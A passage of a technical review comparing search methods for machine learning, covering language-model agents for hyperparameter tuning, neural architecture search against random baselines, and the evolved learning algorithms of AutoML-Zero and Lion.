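A larger model or batch uses more GPU memory, and a run that exceeds the limit crashes without producing a score. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that avoiding these crashes mattered more than searching widely. When LLAMBO used a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, about 60% of its trials ran out of memory, whether it hid failed trials from the language model (64%) or showed them (59%). The two versions' final scores were 0.9873 and 0.9894, respectively, and neither beat random search.

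Avoiding crashes was not enough, however. The agent limited to the 14 settings, using the same small model, lost only 16% of its trials to memory failures but still finished at 0.9908, practically where it had started. It probably improved so little because its 338 trials were tiny variations of much the same configuration. With the 13 numerical settings scaled to run from 0 to 1, successive trials were 0.06 apart on average, whereas two random points in that space are about 1.45 apart.

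Ferreira and colleagues also observed that language models had trouble tracking the state of the search. The agent received its past trials as text, in a growing list of configurations and scores. For each new trial, it had to work out again which region looked promising and how far to step, from hundreds of rows of 14 values. TPE and CMA-ES calculate this by formula after every trial.

Editing code avoids part of the problem, because the current script is a record of what has worked. But this approach requires a more capable model. The code-editing agent's failure rate fell from 19% with the smallest Qwen model to 12% with the larger one and 5% with Opus 4.6. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model, around 90% of runs failed, mostly because the edited code had bugs.

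### How Centaur combines the two

Centaur uses CMA-ES to keep track of the search. On 30% of trials, it prompts the language model with a summary of the optimiser's current centre, step size and covariance matrix, along with the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. The language model can then replace the configuration that CMA-ES proposed, and it nearly always did.

In one run with Qwen, CMA-ES proposed a device batch size of 61, a total batch of 133,143 and attention over the full text in every layer. The language model changed these to 64, 131,072 and short-range attention throughout, and raised one learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3, which produced the best score of the run so far. Powers of two suit the hardware and short-range attention saves memory, which CMA-ES could have discovered only by trial and error.

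This example somewhat overstates the language model's contribution. Over the whole run, the model proposed 88 of the 275 trials and produced 6 of the 24 improvements, a success rate of 7%, against nearly 10% for CMA-ES's proposals. The clearer benefit was consistency. The standard deviation between runs fell from 0.0036 with CMA-ES alone to 0.0005 with Centaur, though these are rough estimates from three runs each. Giving the language model more control made the results worse. When the larger Qwen model decided 80% of trials, it ended at 0.9902, near the default.

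Ferreira and colleagues also claim that a language model with 0.8 billion parameters is enough for Centaur to beat every classical method. The evidence is weak, because that version scored 0.9766 and TPE scored 0.9768, a difference of 0.0002, while the standard deviation between the small model's runs was 0.0008.

### More runs and newer models

Three runs per method are too few to settle differences this small. For paired comparisons Ferreira and colleagues use the one-sided Wilcoxon test, which can't give a p-value below 0.125 with three pairs, even if one method wins all three. By May 2026 they had added more runs and two more Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. TPE's average over eight runs was 0.9755, and that of CMA-ES was 0.9774. The language-model methods had these averages, over eight runs for Centaur with Opus 4.6 and five for the rest:

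| Method | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent limited to 14 settings | 0.9757 | 0.9752 | 0.9764 |
| Code-editing agent | 0.9753 | 0.9790 | 0.9800 |
| Centaur | 0.9738 | 0.9764 | 0.9780 |

The original ranking changed with the language model. The agent limited to the 14 settings had been the worst method with Qwen, at 0.9904, but it came within 0.001 of TPE with any of the three Claude models. Its earlier failure therefore came from the language model rather than from a general weakness of agents in a fixed search space.

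Centaur's lead is also less secure than it first looked. With Opus 4.6 it still had the best average, but its advantage over TPE narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.055). With the other two models it did slightly worse than TPE. Some of that lead may be luck, since Opus 4.6 gave the best of three Centaur results. Opus 4.7, though newer, did worse than Opus 4.6 in two of the three roles, but the differences could be noise.

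On this task, good agents and good classical optimisers perform about equally well, and both improve on the default about four times as much as random search does. TPE is much cheaper to run because it needs no language model.

### A good first guess

If language models know which settings usually work, their advantage should be largest when there are only a few trials. *AgentHPO* (Liu, Gao and Li, 2025), an early study, reported that a language-model agent matched and often surpassed the best human trials on 12 tasks. However, it is easy to credit the language model with knowledge that came from somewhere else.

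In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) found that a tuning agent's entire early lead over random search came from a fixed default configuration, which the agent tested before its first call to the language model. The agent was based on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and was tested on eight tabular data sets. After one trial, its accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 83.7% for random search. Similar systems also start with a fixed default.

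The language model's own proposals added 0.4 percentage points over the next 11 trials, but nothing on fresh test data. When Rodrigues and colleagues started random search from the same default, the agent led by 0.2 points after two trials, had lost its lead by the fifth and was 0.4 points behind after 12. On one data set, the agent stayed near the default and scored 73.3% on test data, while random search with 40 trials reached 82.4%. Staying close to the starting point also held back the Qwen agent on Karpathy's task.

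Asking the language model for a whole set of configurations at once is a fairer test of its knowledge. Attia El Hili, Thomas and colleagues did this in *In-Context Meta-Learning with Large Language Models for Automated Model and Hyperparameter Selection*, using 22 prediction contests from the website Kaggle. They described each data set to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and asked for ten configurations, each including the type of classifier or regression model. They trained all ten, combined the predictions and looked up where the result would have placed among the human entries.

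| How the ten configurations were chosen | Average percentile among contest entries |
|---|---|
| Language model, shown good configurations from other tasks | 72.7 |
| Language model, shown only the data set's description | 70.4 |
| Random picks from the good configurations | 70.0 |
| Bayesian optimisation, type of model chosen at random | 65.7 |

Random picks were a strong baseline here because every configuration in the pool came from a long automated search on some other task. Choosing at random from this pool beat ten trials of Bayesian optimisation by more than four points. The optimiser was HEBO, with which Huawei's team had won the 2020 challenge, but it was at a disadvantage with so few trials and was further handicapped by the random choice of model type.

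Without any examples, the language model's knowledge helped about as much as the pool of past successes. With the examples, the model scored 2.7 points higher than random picks. Extensive search on the contest tasks themselves found combinations that scored 77.7, so the language model closed about 35% of the gap between random picks and that score.

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger lead for agents. The benchmark uses 30 experiments from recent research code and gives each method five trials. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches the starting configuration and 1 matches the published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.41 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.31, compared with −0.03 for random search and −0.11 for TPE.

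The scoring rule makes this lead look larger than it is. Huai and colleagues scored the fifth trial rather than the best of the five. An agent can return to its best configuration at the end, but the fifth draw of a random search is no better on average than the first. TPE may have had the same disadvantage, because common software draws its first ten trials at random. The benchmark does show that agents can learn from a handful of results. When the researchers withheld the trial results from one of the better open-weight models, its score fell from 0.15 to 0.05.

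### Letting the agent operate the optimiser

Centaur uses the language model on a fixed share of trials. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Sara, a language-model agent that makes the final choice of every trial. Sara can request proposals from a Bayesian optimiser, check its surrogate's predictions, narrow the search ranges or ignore the optimiser altogether.

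They tested it on three neural-network tuning problems, with ten runs per method and newer language models than those in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison. The table gives the median distance from the best known result, so lower is better. Sobol points are an evenly spread version of random search, and Ax is a standard tool for Bayesian optimisation.

| Method | Airlines | Covertype | Dionis |
|---|---|---|---|
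| Sobol points | 2.29 | 10.40 | 12.52 |
| Centaur (Opus 4.8) | 2.78 | 9.36 | 15.57 |
| LLAMBO (Opus 4.8) | 1.21 | 3.38 | 4.95 |
| Ax | 1.30 | 3.63 | 3.01 |
| Sara (Opus 4.8) | 1.21 | 3.50 | 2.60 |
| Sara (GPT-5.5) | 1.00 | 3.41 | 2.42 |

Centaur did worse than Sobol points on two of the three problems, so its success on Karpathy's task did not carry over. Brunzema and colleagues suggest that Centaur loses time at the start, when CMA-ES runs alone. Sara did at least slightly better than Ax on every problem. It led mainly in the early trials, because the written description of the task pointed it to a sensible region that Ax had to find by searching.

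This advantage disappeared on artificial test functions with disguised names and no description. Sara performed about as well as Ax by relying on its optimiser, while LLAMBO, which has no separate surrogate model to fall back on, was sometimes worse than random sampling. So the language model contributes knowledge of the subject, and the optimiser contributes a systematic search. Sara's developers ran these comparisons themselves, so an independent test on Karpathy's task would be more convincing.

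Knowledge of the subject can matter more when bad configurations crash. *ATTUNE* (2026) describes an agent that tunes large language model training for speed, a problem with many memory limits. In its tests on two models, 51% and 67% of random search's runs failed. On GLM-4.5, a large open-weight model, ATTUNE's speed-up was more than four times that of random search, the best alternative. With three attempts per method, though, the p-value was 0.10. Avoiding crashes was again not enough for a rival system of language-model agents, which found no speed-up on GLM-4.5 even though only 19% of its runs failed.

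### Outside the 14 settings

A fixed list of settings allows a fair comparison with classical optimisers, but it prevents the agent from making changes outside the list. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) gives an idea of how much such changes can help. Starting from a score of 1.0069 on a different type of GPU, a plain agent loop like Karpathy's stopped improving at about 0.977 after about 255 runs. A search that also used a model of its past results to guide its code changes reached 0.934, an improvement 2.4 times as large.

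These figures come from a single example of each search, and they can't be compared directly with Ferreira and colleagues' scores because the hardware was different. Still, the guided search improved on its starting point by 0.073 bits per byte, while the best method limited to the 14 settings gained 0.017. Much of the possible improvement on this task seems to come from code changes that TPE or CMA-ES could not make unless someone had already thought of them and turned them into settings.

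## Neural architecture search: when random choice nearly matched sophisticated search

A neural network's architecture is the set of operations it performs, their order, and which layers pass their output to which. Neural architecture search automates the choice of architecture. It is a kind of hyperparameter tuning, but nearly all the settings are discrete, and there are often 10^18 combinations or more. Most of directed search's apparent lead in early comparisons disappeared when other researchers gave random search a fair budget, even though one might expect directed search to win easily in spaces of that size.

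### The three parts of an architecture search

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides the problem into a search space, a search method and a way of evaluating candidates.

Most search spaces describe only a small block of layers, called a cell, and people decide how to stack copies of it. One widely used space comes from DARTS (differentiable architecture search), a 2018 method. Its cells for image recognition have four nodes. Each node takes two earlier outputs and applies an operation to each, such as a convolution, which slides a small filter over the image, or pooling, which summarises neighbouring values. An architecture consists of a normal cell and a reduction cell, which shrinks the image, and there are about 10^18 possible pairs.

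The search method determines which candidates are considered. Researchers have tried random search, evolutionary search, Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices according to a reward. DARTS replaces each choice between operations with a weighted mixture of all of them, adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and then keeps the operation with the largest weight.

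Evaluating candidates takes most of the compute. Li and Talwalkar estimate that fully training one candidate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, takes four hours on a GPU. Stopping poor candidates early reduces the average to 19 minutes, and weight sharing reduces it to less than one minute.

Weight sharing trains one large network that contains every candidate architecture. At each training step, the program picks a candidate, runs a batch of data through only that candidate's operations, and updates their weights. Candidates with the same convolution in the same place share its weights. Once the large network is trained, the program can score any candidate on validation data with no further training. ENAS (efficient neural architecture search) introduced the technique in 2018 and cut the compute for a search from thousands of GPU-days to about one, according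 to *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019). But because the weights have to suit many candidates at once, a candidate's score may differ from what it would achieve if trained alone.

### Reinforcement learning and evolution

The modern field began with Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They used a small network, the controller, to describe an image classifier one item at a time: the height, width and number of filters in each layer, and which earlier layers it connects to. With 64 combinations of filter settings per layer, a 15-layer network has about 10^27 possible versions before counting the connections.

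For each description, they built the network, trained it for 50 epochs and used its validation accuracy to compute a reward R. They then changed the controller's weights θ in proportion to

(R − b) ∇ log P(architecture; θ),

where P is the probability that the controller would write that description, and b is a running average of recent rewards. An architecture that does better than average becomes more probable, along with others that share its features. The learned controller makes this a directed search.

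The search ran on 800 GPUs for two weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). The best of 12,800 architectures had an error of 4.47% on CIFAR-10. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which reduced the error to 3.65%. The two best human designs in their comparison reached 3.74% and 3.46%. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, the search found a design with a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word, so lower is better. On the same task, the controller found better networks than random search did.

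Evolutionary search soon did as well. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search in one cell-based search space, using the same code to build, train and test the networks. They tuned the evolutionary and reinforcement learning methods beforehand, then ran each of the three methods five times. Each run trained 20,000 small networks, which took 450 GPUs about a week, so the 15 runs used roughly 130 GPU-years.

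Real and colleagues describe evolution as "random search plus selection". Their evolutionary search kept a population of 100 networks. In each cycle it drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate, and randomly changed one operation or connection in the copy. The new network then replaced the oldest in the population.

Evolution reached half of the maximum accuracy in roughly half the time that reinforcement learning needed. Real and colleagues declined to measure the speed difference more precisely because it depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. By the end of the runs, the two methods had similar accuracy, and both were ahead of random search. When they enlarged the best networks from each run, the evolved ones were more accurate than the random ones for a similar amount of computation. The evolved networks were about as accurate as those from reinforcement learning but needed less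 computation to run. The best evolved network had an error of 3.34% on CIFAR-10, against 3.41% for a network of about the same size from an earlier reinforcement learning study.

So selection by score helped in this space, but a learned controller did not improve the final accuracy. In smaller experiments, evolution again did at least as well as reinforcement learning on all five combinations of data set and search space.

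Removing the oldest network instead of the worst helped evolution cope with noise. A network can score well by luck, and if it stays in the population, it can produce many mediocre descendants. When every network is soon removed, a design survives only if its copies also train well. Real and colleagues checked this explanation on a noisy version of the OneMax problem from the first section. Removing the oldest was never worse there, and it was clearly better when there were many choices to get right.

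### Random search with a fair budget

By 2019, many faster methods existed, most based on weight sharing, but their developers had hardly tested them against random search. Li and Talwalkar point out that the ENAS paper compared its result with a single random architecture. The DARTS paper used the best of eight random architectures on text and the best of 24 on images.

Two stronger baselines in the DARTS search space were both forms of random search. The first added early stopping through successive halving, as in Hyperband, and kept the best quarter of the architectures at each round. With a budget similar to that of DARTS, it evaluated more than 300 architectures on Penn Treebank and more than 700 on CIFAR-10. The second added weight sharing. It trained the shared weights on randomly chosen architectures, used them to score thousands of other random architectures, and fully trained the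 best few.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |

DARTS reduced the image error by about half a percentage point compared with the original baseline, but by only 0.07 points compared with random search with weight sharing, which did slightly better than DARTS on text. Random search did worse in Li and Talwalkar's repeat runs, averaging 2.92% error on images over six runs and ending at 56.5 in a second run on text. DARTS therefore probably has a small real lead on images, while on text the two methods differ by less than two runs of random search do.

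Random search with weight sharing is partly guided, because it uses the shared weights as a surrogate model to choose which random proposals to train. The experiment shows that when random search and DARTS can both evaluate candidates with little compute, a learned way of proposing them adds very little. The version of random search with early stopping has no surrogate model, and it trailed DARTS by 0.25 points on images and 0.5 on text.

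### A single random network

Yu and colleagues used an even weaker baseline, random choice with no search at all. They ran ENAS, DARTS and a third method called NAO (neural architecture optimization) ten times each, and trained each chosen network from scratch. They then compared these networks with ten drawn at random from the same space and trained in the same way. The p-values in the table give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the method were no different from random choice.

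| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | p | CIFAR-10 accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 60.13 | – | 96.44% | – |
| ENAS | 59.88 | 0.73 | 96.79% | 0.01 |
| DARTS | 60.61 | 0.62 | 96.62% | 0.20 |
| NAO | 61.99 | 0.02 | 96.86% | <0.01 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the methods significantly outperforms random sampling. That is right for text, where NAO was significantly worse than random sampling, but too strong for images. On CIFAR-10, ENAS and NAO were 0.35 and 0.42 percentage points more accurate than random sampling (10% and 12% fewer errors), and these differences were statistically significant over ten runs. Still, these are small gains for a whole search. The best of the ten random networks scored 96.74%, about the same as ENAS's average.

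Such small gains could mean that the space contained nothing much better, or that the methods failed to find it. To find out which, Yu and colleagues tested the methods on spaces where they knew how good every network was. One was NASBench-101, a public table of 423,624 small image networks that its creators had already trained and tested. The average accuracy in the table is 90.9% and the best is 95.1%, so some networks were much better than average. The best networks that NAO, DARTS and ENAS found in ten runs each ranked about 19,600th, 57,100th and 96,900th.

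Ten random draws have a good chance of including a network better than the best one each method found. The probability that all ten would rank below NAO's best network is (1 − 19,552/423,624)^10, or 62%. The same probability is 24% for DARTS and 7% for ENAS. The final network NAO selected was always one of the random networks it had started with.

The main fault was weight sharing. Yu and colleagues compared the ranking of networks by shared weights with the true ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau averaged 0.195 on NASBench-101, so ranking by shared weights ordered two networks correctly only about 60% of the time. In a small space of 32 text networks, tau was −0.004, no better than chance. Search methods that learn from such scores are therefore learning mostly from noise.

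ENAS and NAO both improved a lot when given the true accuracies from the table instead. Their best networks ranked 4,610th and 3,543rd, and the probability of beating ten random draws rose to 90% and 92%. This shows that accurate scores matter, but the comparison was unequal because the methods could look up many networks in each run while random choice got one. With true scores, random choice would need about 120 networks on average to find one that ranked as high as NAO's best.

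### The value of the training recipe

In *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (2019), Yang, Esperança and Carlucci extended the comparison to eight search methods and five image data sets. For each method and data set, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the method's search space, and trained both groups of architectures with the method's training recipe. They calculated how much more accurate the searched networks were, as a percentage of the random networks' accuracy.

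The searched networks did better in 27 of the 40 comparisons and worse in 13. The gains ranged from −3.4% to +2.9% and averaged 0.14%. Only one method, a variant of DARTS, beat the average random architecture on all five data sets. The highest average gain, almost 1%, came from NSGANET, an evolutionary search.

Yang and colleagues then took eight random architectures from the DARTS space and varied only the training. The simplest recipe used 600 epochs and no special techniques. The most elaborate used 1,500 epochs, wider networks and several methods for improving accuracy, such as hiding a square patch of each training image. Accuracy differed by more than three percentage points between the two recipes, whereas the largest gain from any search method on the same data was 0.69 points. With the best recipe, one of the eight random networks reached 98.15% accuracy, 0.25 points below the best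 published result at the time.

Differences in training had probably inflated earlier claims for architecture search as well. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) retrained some well-known image networks with the same training recipe. MobileNetV2, which people had designed, had a published accuracy of 72.0%, and MnasNet, which came from a compute-intensive automated search, had 74.5%. With this recipe, MobileNetV2 reached 73.3% and MnasNet stayed at 74.5%, so about half of the apparent gain from the search had come from better training.

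### Why so little was left to find

Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10 to see how much the choice of architecture could matter. The worst scored 96.18% and the best 97.56%, with an average of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points.

Always choosing the best of the 214 networks would gain only 0.53 points of accuracy over choosing at random. By the bell-curve arithmetic of the first section, a budget ratio of 100 at 100 trials would correspond to a gain of only about 0.3 points here. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different random seeds, the accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average, which suggests that about a quarter of the variance among the 214 networks came from training noise.

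A random architecture scored 97% because people had already built most of what they knew about image recognition into the search space. That knowledge had helped cut the error of human-designed networks from 8.81% in 2013 to 3.46% in 2016, according to the comparison table in Zoph and Le's paper, though some of the improvement came from better training. One of the new ideas was the skip connection, which lets a layer's output bypass the layers after it. When Zoph and Le removed all the skip connections from one of the networks their search had found, its error rose from 5.50% to 7.97%. DARTS and similar search spaces build on ideas like this, so every candidate benefits, including the random ones.

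The fixed framework of cells mattered more than the operations inside them. Yang and colleagues built a deliberately poor version of the DARTS search space, replacing its efficient convolutions with plain ones, some as large as 11 by 11 pixels. The accuracy of networks drawn at random from it fell by only 0.18 points. Changing the number of cells, which people normally set by hand, had a much larger effect.

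Directed search could add little in these spaces because the people who built them had already made most of the design choices. Simple methods are also hard to beat in program search with language models when the search space is well chosen.

### Were the benchmarks to blame?

Supporters of directed search can reply that these results reflect poor benchmarks. If every network in a space is good, testing on that space can't show which search method is better. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search*, a 2020 survey, notes that researchers use random search to check how difficult a space is. Bender and colleagues argue that most of the negative results came from small data sets and some from heavily restricted spaces. They add that the newer methods are hard to implement and tune.

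Experiments with plain local search show how much the choice of benchmark can matter. In *Local Search is State of the Art for NAS Benchmarks*, White, Nolen and Savani (2020) tested a local search that changed one operation or connection in an architecture at each step. Averaged over 200 runs per method, it beat all the methods they compared it with, including Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning, on NASBench-101 and the even smaller NASBench-201, which has 15,625 networks.

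Local search failed in the DARTS space, which has 10^18 architectures. Two runs ended with errors of 3.93% and 3.49%, against 3.29% for random search and 2.68% for DARTS. Each architecture has 136 neighbours, compared with 24 in NASBench-201, and in one of the runs 100 tests were not enough to complete a single step. White and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks might be too small to evaluate search methods properly. But they had only one run per setting, so the failure is weak evidence about local search.

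White, Nolen and Savani later changed their view of local search. In *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), they tested the DARTS space again, using a surrogate model instead of training the networks, so they could give every method 300 tests and repeat each search 200 times. With a realistic amount of noise in the scores, local search did about as well as Bayesian optimisation. Without the noise, it beat every other method they tried. The predicted scores may vary more smoothly than real ones, which would favour local search, so these results don't settle how well it would do with real training.

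The effect of noise is clearest on NASBench-201, where White and colleagues could start a local search from every network. When they averaged three training runs per network to reduce the noise, the space had 21 local optima (networks with no better neighbour), and 47% of the searches reached the best network. With single training runs, there were 55 local optima and only 7% of the searches reached the best network. They also replaced the accuracies with random numbers, as with the scrambled scores in the first section. A network with 24 neighbours then has a 1 in 25 chance of beating them all, which predicts 625 local optima. They found 616, and fewer than 1% of the searches reached the best network.

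### Larger spaces and a larger lead

Bender and colleagues tested their argument with TuNAS, a method that combines reinforcement learning and weight sharing. For every decision about the architecture, such as the size of a filter, TuNAS keeps a probability for each option and raises the probabilities of options that lead to good scores. At the end, it picks the most probable option for each decision. They ran TuNAS on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with a fixed limit on how long the network could take to process an image.

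They compared it with random search in three spaces of increasing size. To make the comparison fair to random search, they sampled only networks whose running time was within a millisecond of the target. The table gives percent accuracy on validation images.

| | Smallest space | Enlarged space | Largest space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of architectures | 10^21 | 10^28 | 10^43 |
| Average random network | 74.1 | 72.1 | 71.7 |
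| Standard deviation of random networks | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Best of 50 random networks | 75.4 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| Best of 250 random networks | 75.6 | 74.8 | 74.9 |
| TuNAS | 76.3 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| Best known design | 76.2 | 76.2 | 76.5 |

TuNAS led the best of 50 random networks by 0.9 points in the smallest space and by about 2 points in the larger two. On separate test images, the leads were 1.0, 2.1 and 1.7 points. One TuNAS search used about as much compute as training 15 to 30 random networks, and random search did not catch up even with eight times the compute of TuNAS. It could need far more. On a bell curve, the best of 250 random draws would be about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. Here it was only 1.9 above, so extra draws were helping even less than usual.

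In the smallest space, people had fixed the number of filters in each layer at values close to those that MnasNet's compute-heavy search had found. In the enlarged space, each method had to choose these numbers itself. The best of 50 random networks was 0.8 points less accurate there than in the smallest space, while TuNAS lost nothing. Bender and colleagues also replaced the fixed numbers with two simple rules of thumb and let TuNAS choose everything else. Accuracy on test images fell by 1.0 and 1.5 points. Good filter numbers therefore improved accuracy by a point or more, but random search benefited from them only when people had built them into the space.

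This supports the reply about benchmarks, with two qualifications. First, Bender and colleagues' random search trained every network separately, without weight sharing, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the lead came from learning what to propose and how much from evaluating networks with less compute. Li and Talwalkar had found that learning what to propose made little difference. Second, narrow search spaces can't explain the results on NASBench-101, where much better networks existed but the directed methods missed them because they scored networks unreliably.

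TuNAS also only matched the best designs that experts and earlier searches had found in each space, to within 0.2 points. Random search could not find designs that good in a very large space. All three spaces consisted of layers people had invented, arranged in an order people had chosen. A search that has to build its designs from elementary operations gets much less help from human design, and random choice does far worse in that setting.

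## Learning algorithms evolved from elementary operations: AutoML-Zero and Lion

Random choice did well in architecture search because people had filled the search spaces with good candidates. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) searched for complete machine learning algorithms in a space where almost every candidate is useless. Blind local search outperformed random search there, by a factor that grew into the tens of thousands as good candidates became rarer.

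### How AutoML-Zero builds and tests a program

A candidate in AutoML-Zero is a short program that works on a small memory of numbers, vectors and matrices. Each instruction applies one operation, such as multiplying a vector by a number, and stores the result. Real and colleagues allowed 65 operations, all of which students typically learn by the end of high school. They left out derivatives, so a program that learns by following a gradient has to compute the gradient from simpler operations.

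Every program has three functions. Setup runs once and can set starting values. Predict takes the features of one example, such as the pixels of an image, and writes a prediction. Learn gets the correct answer and can change anything in memory. Training runs Predict and then Learn on each training example. After training, Predict runs alone on new examples, and its errors determine the program's score.

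AutoML-Zero used the age-based evolution that had worked for image networks. Each cycle removes the oldest candidate rather than the worst. A mutation inserts or removes an instruction, rewrites a whole function at random, or changes one argument of an instruction.

### Rarer solutions, larger advantage

Real and colleagues first measured how rare acceptable programs are, using simple problems in which a program must predict a number from eight inputs. In the linear tasks, that number is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the affine tasks add a constant. The weights differ between tasks, so the program has to learn them. They counted a program as acceptable if its average error was lower than that of a hand-designed model trained by gradient descent.

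The table gives *AutoML-Zero*'s results for finding a whole program and for finding only the Learn function. The last column follows from the other two.

| Task | Share of random programs that are acceptable | Evolution's success rate relative to random search | Programs evolution tests per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Learn only | 1 in 10^6 | 2.9 | 340,000 |
| Linear, whole program | 1 in 10^7 | 5.6 | 1.8 million |
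| Affine, Learn only | 1 in 10^9 | 150 | 6.7 million |
| Affine, whole program | 1 in 10^12 | 23,000 | 43 million |

Acceptable programs are a million times rarer in the last row than in the first, but evolution needs only about 130 times as many tests. At 10,000 programs per second on one processor core, the fastest rate Real and colleagues report, random search would take about three years to find an affine program, while evolution would take a little over an hour.

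The likely reason is that a partial solution to these tasks scores better than none. A program that learns the weights but not the constant makes smaller errors on an affine task than one that learns nothing. Selection can keep that program until a mutation adds the missing part, whereas random search has to produce both parts in the same draw. Going from whole linear programs to whole affine ones multiplied the number of tests by 100,000 for random search and by 24 for evolution.

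Suppose a program needs four parts, and each part comes up once in a thousand random attempts. Random search then needs 1,000^4, or 10^12, attempts to find all four at once. If each part raises the score on its own, a search that keeps each part it finds needs only about 4,000. Evolution's 43 million tests lie between these extremes, which suggests that several instructions often had to be right together before the score improved. If no partial program scored better than any other, as in the Needle problem, evolution would have no advantage however rare the solutions were.

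Most of the evolutionary runs failed. By the figures above, only about one run in 4,300 found an affine program. Each run tested 10,000 programs, a length Real and colleagues had chosen to suit evolution. They counted at most one success per run, which works slightly against evolution. They also restricted the operations to those a known solution uses and fixed the length of each function to match that solution. Without these restrictions, random search would not have found any solutions.

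### Rediscovering backpropagation

For the next, harder problem, Real and colleagues generated the right answers with small two-layer neural networks that had random weights, and random search no longer found a solution. When they used a single network, evolution copied its weights into the program. When they used 100 different networks, the program had to learn the weights, and evolution arrived at a two-layer network trained by backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients layer by layer. The evolved update for the second layer was only approximately correct, because it used only whether each unit was active, while the exact gradient also depends on how active it is. The researchers had again limited the operations to those that such a network needs.

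For the main experiments they dropped that restriction, allowed 58 operations in Predict and in Learn, and started from empty programs. Each task was to distinguish two classes of small, compressed images. One experiment ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days (about 137 core-years) and tested a trillion algorithms, according to the team's entry for a prize in evolutionary computing, *automl zero humies competition entry*.

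In the run that the paper traces in detail, each step improved the algorithm, so selection could keep it. The first improvement was a linear model that did not learn. A flawed form of gradient descent came next, then a correct one, and later a nonlinear model and normalised gradients.

In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved algorithm beat a two-layer neural network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. The best evolved algorithm reached 84.1% accuracy on full-size images, compared with 82.2% for the neural network and 77.7% for a linear model. Real and colleagues tuned both baselines with as much compute as they used to discover and tune the evolved algorithm. The best algorithm also beat the neural network on three other data sets, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

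To find out which parts of the program mattered, they removed parts one at a time and retuned the rest. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points without its form of weight averaging, by 1.5 without the multiplication of two versions of the input, by 1.2 without normalised gradients and by 0.2 without added noise. Researchers already knew all of these techniques. In a blog post also titled *AutoML-Zero*, Real and Liang (2020) acknowledged that the method had not yet produced a fundamentally new algorithm. The search space also could not express convolutions, which good image classifiers of the time relied on.

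### Shortcuts that people added

The designers also gave the evolutionary search a lot of help. Real and colleagues tested four shortcuts by adding them one after another, with 30 runs at each stage. These runs used 1,000 processes and a smaller set of operations.

| Search method | Runs that beat a plain neural network |
|---|---|
| Evolution in separate processes | 0 of 30 |
| + exchange of programs between processes | 0 of 30 |
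| + skipping of duplicate programs | 4 of 30 |
| + handwritten digits as a second source of tasks | 8 of 30 |
| + early stopping of weak programs | 16 of 30 |

To detect duplicates, the system trains each program on ten examples, tests it on ten more and compares the 20 predictions with those of earlier programs. If they match, it reuses the old score, which makes the search four times as fast. Early stopping abandons programs that fall short of the best quarter of the population, which speeds up the search by another factor of five. The search needed compute as well as the shortcuts. With all four shortcuts but only 100 processes, one run in ten succeeded, and with ten processes none did.

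People had to repair some of the evolved programs after the search. These programs took their learning rate from an unrelated quantity that happened to have a suitable size, such as the length of a vector, and failed on larger images. Real and colleagues found the lines responsible by reading the code, replaced them with constants and tuned the constants by random search.

The last experiments in AutoML-Zero showed that blind mutation could adapt a working design to a new problem. They started from the evolved neural network instead of an empty program. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise to the network, which helps to prevent overfitting, but none of 30 did so with 800 examples. When training was short, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training was ten times longer.

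### Lion: evolution from a human design

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, used a similar search to improve on the best human-designed optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights. They started from AdamW, the most widely used optimiser. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and it moves the weight in proportion to m/√v. It also shrinks the weights slightly at each step (weight decay).

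In the search that produced Lion, each candidate was a list of statements built from 45 mathematical functions, and the gradient was one of the inputs, unlike in AutoML-Zero. By Chen and colleagues' formula, there are about 3 × 10^36 possible ten-line programs with ten variables and two arguments per line. They tested more than two million random programs on a small training task, and the best was significantly worse than AdamW.

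The evolutionary search that produced Lion began with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW and inserted, deleted or altered program statements at random. It beat both random search and a search that could change only AdamW's constants, though each of these baselines had four times as much compute.

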